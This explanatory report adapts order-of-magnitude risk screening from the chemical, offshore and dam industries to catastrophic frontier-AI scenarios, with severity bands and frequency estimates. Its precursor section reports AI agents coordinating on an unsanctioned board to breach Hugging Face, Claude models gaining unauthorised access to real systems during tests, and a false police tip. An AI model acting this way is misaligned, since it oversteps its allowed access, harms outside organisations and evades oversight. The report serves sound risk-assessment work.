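# Order-of-magnitude risk screening for catastrophic AI scenarios whose frequencies are poorly known

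## What order-of-magnitude screening is and why AI risk might need it

Order-of-magnitude risk screening sorts a long list of possible accidents using rough numbers. A team estimates how much harm each accident would do and how often to expect it, both to within a factor of ten (one order of magnitude). It then decides which accidents it can set aside, which need action now and which need a detailed study before a decision. Chemical companies, offshore oil operators and dam engineers all use versions of the method. It is harder to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because most of the catastrophes that people fear from it have never happened, so their frequency can't be estimated from past records.

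### The basic terms

Screening defines risk as the combination of how often a harm happens and how bad it is. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods that developers of artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries, also cites the definition "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is too broad to put on a grid.

At a chemical plant, a control loop made up of a level sensor, a computer and a valve keeps a storage tank from overfilling. One day the loop fails, flammable liquid runs over the top, a spark ignites it and the fire kills a worker. The loop's failure is the initiating event, meaning the first event in a chain that leads to harm unless a safeguard stops it. The whole chain, from that one cause to that one consequence, is a scenario, which is the unit a team screens. A different cause or consequence makes a separate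 scenario, such as a driver pumping in too much liquid and causing the same fire, or the loop failing and the liquid running into a river without igniting. AIChE's *LOPA* likewise describes analysts taking cause-consequence pairs one at a time.

Severity is how much harm the scenario does if it happens, in bands a factor of ten wide. One death falls in the band from 1 to 10. Frequency is how often to expect the scenario, per year, for a stated scope, which here is a single tank. Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, give 0.1 per year as a typical value for the failure of a control loop, or once in ten years. Most failures kill nobody. Suppose that the spill ignites one time in ten, and that one time in ten a worker is standing close enough to die. The frequency of the scenario, before any credit for alarms or automatic shutdowns,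 is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

or one death in a thousand years of running the tank. That sounds remote, but on the example grid that Kazarians and Busby print, a single death at this frequency ranks as "Undesirable", and the company must reduce the risk.

A frequency is useless without a stated scope. If one tank causes a death about once in a thousand years, a company with a thousand such tanks should expect about one death every year. Similarly, the frequency for one developer's AI model can easily differ by a factor of ten from the frequency for all models in the world.

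Frequency also differs from probability. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of *f* per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−*f*). The two numbers are nearly equal for rare events, since a frequency of 0.1 per year gives a probability of 9.5%, but they diverge as events become more frequent. At 3 per year, the probability is 95%.

### Three depths of assessment

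The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety on Britain's offshore oil and gas installations. Its Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006, listed on the HSE guidance page *Fire, explosion and risk assessment*, covers what makes a risk assessment "suitable and sufficient". *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, by Ian Whewell, who directed HSE's offshore division, summarises the sheet's staged approach. An operator starts with a qualitative assessment and moves on to a semi-quantitative and then a fully quantitative one only where necessary and appropriate.

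| Depth | What the team works with | The overfilled tank |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Words | "Unlikely, but could kill someone" |
| Semi-quantitative | Numerical ranges, often a factor of ten wide | About 1 in 1,000 per year; 1 to 10 deaths |
| Fully quantitative | A detailed model that calculates frequency and harm with their uncertainties | Spill sizes, vapour spread, ignition sources and staff movements, combined into a frequency for each number of deaths |

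Order-of-magnitude screening belongs to the middle row. The chemical and offshore industries both ended up there, and they came from opposite directions.

### Where the method came from

From the late 1960s, the chemical industry's standard technique for assessing hazards was the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A group of experts goes through a plant section by section, asks what would happen with no flow, more pressure, a lower temperature and so on, and then ranks each hazard in words, based on experience. As Kazarians and Busby describe it, similar scenarios could get different rankings in different studies, or even within one study, so that one plant added safeguards where another did not. Engineers also couldn't use these verbal rankings to work out how reliable a new safeguard had to be. They could do so with full quantitative analysis, which came from the nuclear and aerospace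 industries, but it took so much time and labour that chemical companies kept it for special cases.

During the 1990s several companies developed an intermediate method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies a rough frequency for the initiating event by a rough failure probability for each safeguard. According to AIChE, attendees at a 1997 conference of its Center for Chemical Process Safety agreed that a book on the method was needed, and the book was published in 2001. Since rule changes in 2015, California has required every petroleum refinery in the state to use LOPA or a similar method in its hazard analyses.

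The offshore industry at first relied too heavily on full quantitative risk assessment. In 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people, and the public inquiry found that nobody had properly evaluated the hazards on board. Experts in quantitative assessment gave evidence to the inquiry, and their method became the main way for operators to prove to the regulator that a platform was safe. Whewell describes three problems that followed. Two specialists could reach different conclusions from the same data, and consultants with no part in running the platform wrote many of the assessments. The worst problem was that operators used an "acceptable" total risk to argue against further safety measures, which was the opposite of what the law intended. In 2005 HSE removed the specific requirement for quantitative assessment from the regulations, and it later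 set out the staged approach in its guidance. HSE still considered the full method valuable for comparing options.

Whewell's account is one regulator's recollection, not a study, and it isn't a case against numbers in general. But AI developers could easily repeat the problem it describes. The more elaborate a model is, the harder it is to find the guesses that went into it.

### What dam engineers use it for

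Dam safety offers the closest match to what an AI developer would want from a screening. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a 2019 chapter of guidance for US dam and levee engineers, recommends the method where a full analysis would take too much time, money or data. In a portfolio review, an owner of many dams uses it to get a quick picture of the risks and decide where studies and repairs should come first. Engineers can also use it to go through the potential failure modes of a single dam (the ways it could fail) and choose which ones go on to quantitative analysis, which need more investigation, and which need regular inspection in the meantime.

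The chapter works through the example of a dam 6,400 feet long, with about 250 people living in the area that a breach would flood. Three years earlier, an initial evaluation had identified buckling spillway gates, erosion through the foundation or abutments, and waves washing over the top in a great flood as possible causes of failure. The screening team reviewed these and found a worse problem that was not on the list. Contractors had built the embankment in two phases, to different designs, and had left one end exposed for up to five years before closing the gap. The team put the chance of failure at that joint between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, but had little confidence in the figure because no compelling evidence tied the wet patches nearby to seepage through the joint. The screening led to a plan to monitor and explore the joint, along with new calculations for the gates.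 The rough estimates changed where the engineers looked next, even though they did not settle how dangerous the dam was.

Dam engineers, though, have the advantage of a historical failure rate, which is about 1 in 10,000 per dam per year. A team can start from that rate and ask whether a particular dam is better or worse than average.

### Why AI frequencies are poorly known

AI catastrophes have no such starting point. Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophe" loosely for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and they observe that such events have never happened and most likely will not happen twice. Some of the lesser events that could lead to them might recur, and those can be counted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) singles out loss of control over an AI system as a risk that is hard to measure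 because relevant historical data is lacking.

Even a good incident record would go out of date. A dam changes little over decades, but developers replace and update their models within months, and other companies retrain those models for new purposes and connect them to new tools. Two years without an incident on an older model are therefore weak evidence about its successor. Assessments can also go out of date, because a model can gain abilities after its evaluation, and the evaluators may have failed to draw out abilities it already had. Koessler and Schuett suggest that developers review even their basic lists of risks every three or six months.

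Unlike a flood, someone who wants to misuse a model will look for weak points in its safeguards, trying one approach after another and sharing whatever works. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also report that techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. A safeguard's failure rate in last year's tests may therefore be a poor guide to its failure rate once attackers have had time to work on it.

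Finally, whether harm becomes a catastrophe usually depends on how people behave as well as on the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case in which criminals use AI to collect the email addresses of small businesses, write convincing messages and produce ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. How often this leads to large losses depends on the model, but also on how many criminals try it and how many of their targets fall for the messages, which no test of the model alone can measure. Some harm also builds up over many uses, none of which would look like an accident on its own.

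It is therefore important to distinguish chance variation from lack of knowledge. Chance variation remains even when everyone agrees on the frequency. If a control loop fails once in ten years on average, there is a 37% chance that a given decade passes without a failure and a 26% chance that it brings two or more, and the plant manager cannot learn through research which kind of decade is coming. With lack of knowledge, the frequency itself is in doubt. Suppose experts consider two values equally plausible for some AI scenario: 1 in 100 per year if the model gives attackers real help, and 1 in 100,000 if it does not. The average is about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the higher value, but it is not the correct frequency in either case. An experiment on how much the model helps could show which value is closer.

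For AI catastrophes, lack of knowledge is a much larger source of uncertainty than random variation, and it can span several factor-of-ten bands. A screening team that records only one band loses its most useful information, the width of the range. If it records the whole range, it can still sort many scenarios, because the decision is often the same at both ends.

### What reviewers have recommended for AI

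Koessler and Schuett looked at practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques and kept ten. They strongly recommended three: systematic lists of risks; the Delphi technique, in which experts forecast separately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and revise; and risk matrices, which plot severity against likelihood. Together these make up a good part of a screening. Koessler and Schuett generally preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihoods of AI catastrophes are so hard to quantify, but they thought developers should at least attempt numbers, which make a concern concrete and allow comparisons. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating vulnerability instead, which depends mainly on whether effective controls exist.

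They also raise a problem that applies to screening. Fault trees and event trees, the standard diagrams of how accidents unfold, may be too simple for AI on their own, because they reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to linear chains. A screening scenario is also a linear chain, so it can miss causes such as competition between developers, which could make many scenarios more frequent at once without being the initiating event of any of them.

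Three years later, quantification had made some progress. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks a representative scenario into steps, estimates how it would go without AI, uses test results as evidence of how much AI changes each step, and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers had applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers may express risk estimates in words, ranges or exact figures. One of the code's examples, a grid of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros, is already close to an order-of-magnitude screening.

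Most developers, however, were still using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is. The best argument for trying a screening is that someone has to state a frequency as well as a severity, and other people can then dispute both. The argument against it is that scores can compress uncertainty and suggest a precision that nobody has. Giving ranges and written reasons reduces that danger but does not remove it, and Ziosi and colleagues still consider it an open problem how to present uncertain estimates in a form useful for decisions.

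### The steps in order

1. Write each scenario as one cause leading to one consequence, and assign it a severity band.
2. Estimate the frequency of the scenario, with a range and a stated scope.
3. Place the scenario on the risk matrix.
4. Give credit for safeguards that would stop the scenario independently of one another.
5. Compare the result with the tolerability line, the highest frequency that the organisation accepts for that severity.
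6. Set the scenario aside with the reason on record, act on it now, or send it on for a full quantitative assessment.

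## Writing the scenarios and ranking them by severity

"AI-enabled cyberattack" is a topic, and nobody can estimate how often a topic happens. A team first has to turn each worry into a scenario with one cause and one consequence, for example:

*A criminal group sets out to use developer A's model to attack the control software of a regional electricity grid. The power stays off for a week in winter, and 10 to 100 people die.*

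The initiating event is the group's decision to try. The scenario leaves out the model's refusals, the developer's account monitoring and the grid operator's backup systems because the team will give credit for safeguards in a later step, and including them here would count them twice.

Many published descriptions of AI risk need rewriting before a team can screen them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But a capable model is a standing condition, which has no frequency, and most safeguards act before the release. The team therefore has to add an earlier initiating event, such as a group starting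 to use the model to plan an attack.

### Fixing the scope

The scope comes before any estimate. Suppose that the frequency of some scenario is 1 in 1,000 per year for one model, that each developer runs five similar models and that the industry has ten such developers. If every model adds its own share, the expected number of events is:

| Scope | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
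| One developer | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| The whole industry | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |

The largest figure is 250 times the smallest, even though all the figures describe the same danger. Two people who disagree about a frequency should therefore check whether they are using the same scope.

Adding up the models' shares can also give a wrong total, because attackers can switch models. If one developer's model refuses to help a criminal group, the group may succeed with another company's. The first developer's figure then falls, while the industry's hardly changes. A developer deciding how to protect its own model needs the figure for that model, and a regulator needs the one for the industry.

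*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework with a spreadsheet workbook that requires assessors to record much of this at the start. They enter a time frame, such as one year or five, and a "generational scope", which can be anything from a single dated build to a product series with its expected successors. They also note what access they had and which guardrails they assumed. A time frame of "the system's life" works for a dam or a chemical plant, but a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public has no clear end of life, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A yearly frequency with a stated number of years avoids this problem.

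The scope should also specify whether the screening covers testing before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A screening that covered only the period after release would have excluded that breach.

Finally, the team needs a baseline for the harm that would have occurred without the model. The Bureau of Reclamation counts only the harm that a dam breach adds to what the same flood would have caused if the dam had held. Likewise, if the criminals in the grid scenario could have done just as well with a search engine, the team should not attribute the deaths to the model.

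### How splitting makes a risk look smaller

Suppose the team puts the grid scenario at 1 in 100 per year, and its organisation accepts no more than 1 in 500 for harm of that severity, so the scenario fails. The country has ten regional grids, each with its own software, and the team decides to write a separate scenario for each. If the ten grids are equally likely targets, each scenario has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. All ten pass and the team sets them aside, although the country can still expect a deadly attack once in 100 years. If the team splits each scenario again by ten equally likely types of attacker, it has 100 scenarios at 1 in 10,000 each.

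This can happen without dishonesty, because conscientious teams naturally add detail. The remedy is to split a scenario only when its parts need different safeguards or differ in severity, and to record the total and compare it with the tolerability line. Merging too much causes the opposite problem. A single scenario for all AI-enabled cyberattacks would combine the frequency of petty fraud with the severity of a national blackout.

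### Finding the scenarios

Assessors can find scenarios by working forward from what the model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues have them take one capability, area of knowledge or form of access at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In a typical chain, advanced reasoning makes it possible to exploit a software flaw, which causes critical infrastructure to fail and harms the public.

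The method is only as good as its list of capabilities, which comes largely from tests that can miss abilities the model already has. Working forward from capabilities also favours scenarios in which the model is dangerously good at something. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask separately about incompetence, such as an AI with a flawed grasp of cause and effect making decisions at a nuclear power plant. A team can go through pairs of capabilities, but groups of three or more quickly become too numerous to check, so for those the framework uses catalogues of known and imagined threats.

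A team can also start from a harm and work backward to what must have happened first. Mass manipulation of the public, for example, would require a model of human psychology good enough to predict how people respond, which would require sophisticated reasoning and extensive knowledge of human behaviour. Working backward can reveal causes that capability tests don't cover, but only for harms the team has already thought of, and people think most readily of harms that resemble past disasters.

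The quickest approach is to borrow published pathway models. Chin maps six: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Each has a flowchart of an example scenario and a comparison with a historical precedent. Chin included the first three because AI companies already test for them, so a company that borrows them will mostly find risks it has already considered. Each flowchart also shows only one route to the harm. If every developer starts from these six models, they will all miss the same scenarios.

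It makes sense to work forward and backward separately, ideally with different people, and then compare the lists. If a scenario appears on only one list, the team should find out why the other method missed it. Neither method is good at finding harms that come from many parties reacting to one another. Chin recommends looking for these with techniques such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions across a whole system instead of following a single chain of events.

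### Scenarios nobody has listed

All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the scenario. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limitation of current AI risk analysis. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts tend to judge the future only by the first group, a tendency the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

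The difficulty shows up in even the simplest insurance mathematics. An insurer can write the total loss up to time *t* as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, the insurer needs a probability distribution for Z, and therefore some idea of what could go wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues propose making the imagining of catastrophes routine. One group writes detailed catastrophe stories, including what might have prevented or limited the harm. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each story. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats, so that people gradually imagine events they had previously missed. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent. This seems right, since people who have spent weeks on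 a story are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

The model for writing these scenarios is an exercise that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set for insurers. In the exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium north-east across the city. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries. This detail makes severity far easier to estimate, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area.

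The same detail makes frequency harder to estimate. The passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote is a request for losses, without probabilities, so it is a precedent for only half of their proposal. A bomb at that corner on that Tuesday is extremely unlikely, and a team that used that frequency would be splitting the scenario far too finely. It should use the detailed story to estimate severity and then estimate the frequency of the whole class, such as a radiological bomb in any large US city. Vivid detail can also make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. No one can measure how much of the unimagined group is left, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove the underlying ambiguity, though they expect it to restrain both complacency and alarm.

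### Two existing severity scales

With a list of scenarios in hand, the team needs a scale for the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues define six levels:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
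| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If F(k) is the *k*th number in the sequence, then

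upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded.

Level 1 therefore ends at 21, which rounds to 20. Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, level 4 at about 3.5 million and level 5 at about 503 million.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose a progression that speeds up because AI harms can cascade from local incidents to global ones. They picked its starting point to give practical values, so the formula is a convenient way to space the levels rather than a finding about how AI disasters grow. It also makes the levels very uneven, and coarser for severe scenarios, where a mistake would do the most harm. Level 1 spans a factor of 20 and level 5 a factor of about 140, so a scenario with 4 million deaths ranks equal to one with 400 million.

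Some entries look like errors. Damage equals $10 million per death in the first three levels and the fifth. At that rate, level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably missing a zero. The row for people who lose their jobs for a year or more follows a pattern of roughly 300 per death. It rises from 300 to 6,000, 200,000 and 12 million, then drops to 15,000 at level 5, where the pattern would give about 1 billion. The $400 trillion at level 6 also breaks the damage pattern, but perhaps on purpose, since 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to $5,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The workbook was still an alpha release when the paper came out, so these entries are worth checking against the latest version before using the scale.

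Dam engineers use a simpler scale. The Bureau of Reclamation's has five levels, based on the average number of deaths: below 1, 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000. The matching economic losses run from below $10 million to above $10 billion. The scale is easy to combine with factor-of-ten frequencies because its levels also rise by factors of ten, but it stops far too low for AI, since a disaster that killed 2,000 people would be in the same level as one that killed 2 billion.

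The Bureau's guidance focuses on deaths because other flood damage is generally proportional to them. This does not hold for AI, where a cyberattack could cost billions of dollars without killing anyone. An AI scale therefore needs both columns, and a scenario should take the higher of its two ranks. The guidance also warns against using the columns to calculate the value of a human life, because they exist only to sort scenarios.

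### What counts as catastrophic

Lawmakers and companies have set their own thresholds for severe harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the threshold in California's frontier AI law as the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion, a difference too small to matter in an order-of-magnitude screening. New York's original version started at 100 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

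A screening team can borrow these numbers but should be careful with the conditions attached. Under the RAISE Act, the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up over thousands of uses. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The grid scenario might not qualify if the criminals supervised the model closely, even if 100 people died. Lost share value doesn't count as damage. These conditions may make sense for deciding what a company has to report, but they exclude some of the ways people can be harmed.

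OpenAI has two severity thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second threshold is more than a hundred times higher in dollar terms. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

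Researchers often use "catastrophic" for greater harm than the laws do. Chin, following Koessler and Schuett, uses it for harm such as several million deaths. Across the laws and the research, the harms described by the word differ in size by a factor of up to nearly 100,000, so a screening should state a severity band and use the word sparingly.

### A scale with even steps

Since the world has about 8 billion people, ten bands, each a factor of ten wide, are enough to cover everything from a single death to everyone:

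| Band | Deaths | Damage | Thresholds in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | $10 million to $100 million | |
| 2 | 10 to 100 | $100 million to $1 billion | California and New York law, by people |
| 3 | 100 to 1,000 | $1 billion to $10 billion | California and New York law, by money |
| 4 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion | Top level for dams; OpenAI's "severe harm", by people |
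| 5 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI's "severe harm", by money |
| 6 | 100,000 to 1 million | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | |
| 7 | 1 million to 10 million | $10 trillion to $100 trillion | "Several million deaths" |
| 8 | 10 million to 100 million | Over $100 trillion | |
| 9 | 100 million to 1 billion | | |
| 10 | Over 1 billion | | |

The money column stops at band 8 because $100 trillion is close to the world economy's annual output. The laws and OpenAI count serious injuries along with deaths, so their positions in the table are approximate. A team that wants to screen only catastrophes can start at band 2 or higher, as long as it writes down where it started and why.

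### Why severity comes first

For many AI scenarios, a team can estimate severity much more precisely than frequency. The death toll from a week without power depends on the size of the region, the weather and the number of patients who rely on machines at home, and past blackouts offer some guidance. How often criminals will use an AI model to cause such a blackout could easily be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. If the team ranked scenarios by frequency multiplied by severity, the order would mostly reflect its guesses about frequency.

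Ranking by severity first gives a more stable order and shows where work on frequency is worth the effort. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly have assessors use a first impression of severity to choose which pathways to analyse. The argument for this approach is weaker when severity is as uncertain as frequency. Loss of control, for example, could mean anything from a weekend of repairs to the end of civilisation.

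The drawback of ranking by severity is that remote scenarios get the most attention. Suppose one scenario would kill 5 million people and has a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year, while another would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10 per year. The first ranks five bands higher, but it causes an average of 0.05 deaths a year, while the second causes 5, a hundred times as many. A team that spent its whole month at the top of the list would neglect the scenario that was likely to kill people within a decade.

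Adding steps to a scenario can also push it up the list. For example, the blackout might lead to riots, the riots might bring down the government, and a neighbouring country might then invade. If each step follows only one time in ten, the invasion is a thousand times rarer than the blackout, yet it ranks higher on severity. The team should write out each added step with a reason to expect it, and keep the shorter version on the list as a separate scenario. Severity should decide only which scenarios the team looks at first. Every scenario should get at least a quick frequency estimate before the team sets it aside.

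### Scenarios with a range of outcomes

The same cause can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that an attack on electricity grids happens once in 100 years. Ninety percent of the time it kills about 20 people, 9% of the time about 2,000, and 1% of the time about 200,000. The average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.09 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 200,000 ≈ 2,200 deaths,

which falls in band 4. Yet nine attacks out of ten would land in band 2, and more than 90% of the average comes from the rarest outcome. Dam engineers can use averages because the number of people living below a dam limits how far the outcomes can spread. For AI an average can hide both the usual case and the worst one.

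Wisakanto and colleagues allow several pairs of severity and likelihood for one scenario, which is better than allowing only one. It is safest to record each likelihood as the frequency of *at least* that much harm. For example, a team might estimate that attacks kill at least 10 people once in 100 years, at least 1,000 once in 1,000 years, and at least 100,000 once in 10,000 years. Dividing the outcomes into narrower categories doesn't change these figures, so the team cannot make a scenario look rarer that way.

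Some scenarios have no obvious upper limit on severity. The team should first look for a physical limit, such as the number of people a grid serves or the number of machines running the vulnerable software. If it finds none, it should put the worst version in band 10, note that it looked for a limit, and put less severe versions in lower bands. An average severity would be useless because it would depend almost entirely on the worst outcome someone chose to include.

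Death counts also do a poor job of ranking the most severe scenarios. A disaster that killed half of humanity and one that killed everyone differ by only a factor of two and fall in the same band, but only the second would end all future generations. Chin treats existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic ones. And a gradual loss of control to AI systems might kill nobody. Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this by listing other harms at the same level as 500 million deaths, including "near-total value capture by AI" in the economy. Equating such an outcome with a number of deaths is a value judgement that more data will not settle. The team should mark these scenarios separately and name the person who decided where they rank.

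## Estimating a frequency for something that has never happened

A team has no past cases of the grid attack to count, so it has to estimate the frequency from indirect evidence: the time that has passed without the event, lesser events that could have led to it, known rates for something similar, and expert opinion. The estimate leaves out safeguards for now, as the scenario does.

### What a clean record rules out

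If an event happens at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

By the rule of three, four years without an event give a 95% upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 events per year, because at any higher rate four such years in a row would be less than 5% likely. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 per year, a developer would need 30,000 years without an event.

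Pooling similar models helps a little. Twenty models that each ran for two years without the event make 40 model-years, which lowers the bound to 0.075 per model per year. But the calculation assumes that all the models share one rate, and the newest model, which the team cares about most, is usually the one that differs from the rest. Counting uses instead of years doesn't help. If a model has a billion conversations in a year without a disaster, the bound is 3 in a billion per conversation. With another billion conversations next year, the bound is again 3 per year.

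A record with no events also supports the 3/T bound only if the developer would have noticed every event. If the developer would have noticed only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/T.

The upper bound is easy to mistake for a best guess. One common way to get a central estimate is to count zero events as half an event, which after four years gives 0.5/4, or 1 in 8 per year. But this formula uses only the length of the record, so it would also give 1 in 8 for an alien invasion. A clean record of a few years is too short to show that a frequency is low, though it can rule out high ones.

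### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that shares the first steps of a catastrophe. Several precursors occurred in 2026 to scenarios in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) act outside their developer's control. The largest was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

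After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from transcripts the search had missed. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

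Three incidents in 141,006 runs give a rate of about 1 in 47,000 per run, but a team could reasonably count the events differently. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the three incidents involved six runs. All three also happened in tests built by the same outside company, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, so they may be one event.

| Events counted | Out of | Rate |
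|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1 faulty test setup | 141,006 runs | 1 in 141,000 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 5,000 times the lowest. The bottom row is the least useful, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for a closer look. Chance widens the range further. With 141,006 runs, the 95% interval is 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 for three independent events, and 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 for a single event.

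A screening needs a frequency per year. All four of Anthropic's incidents fell in the first seven months of 2026, which makes about seven a year for one developer's testing. To get from there to a catastrophe, the team multiplies by the chance of each remaining step. Suppose that one incident in 100 reaches a system on which lives depend, and that one in 100 of those disables it for long enough to kill someone:

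7 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0007 per year, or about 1 in 1,400.

The 7 comes from records, but the other two numbers are guesses that the incidents barely constrain. The six incidents are the breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases, and one described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Even if none of the six killed anyone, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next incident will kill someone is 39%, because (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05.

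The counts are also incomplete. In the autumn, a wider review at Anthropic found milder cases, including a false tip about a homicide that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of a two-month episode, and quotes a member of Congress who points out that companies report such incidents voluntarily. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Estimating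 a rate from a total like this also requires counting the runs without incidents.

The rate may not apply to ordinary use, because the models in Anthropic's four cases were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards of released models. It may no longer apply to testing either, since Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Precursors are most useful for showing that an estimate is too low. Suppose that in 2025 a team had estimated the frequency of an agent breaking into another organisation's systems during testing at 1 in 1,000 per year for one developer. Within a year, the team would have had to abandon that estimate and reconsider every scenario it had set aside because of it.

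### Starting from a known rate

Dam engineers move up or down from their historical rate of 1 in 10,000 per year according to the evidence about a possible failure. The Bureau of Reclamation ties each band to a description of the evidence:

| Category | Frequency per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Failure needs several events, most or all with a negligible chance |
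| Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Possible, but no compelling evidence of a flaw |
| Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A known flaw, with the key evidence leaning towards "less likely" |
| High | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A known flaw, with the key evidence leaning towards "more likely" |
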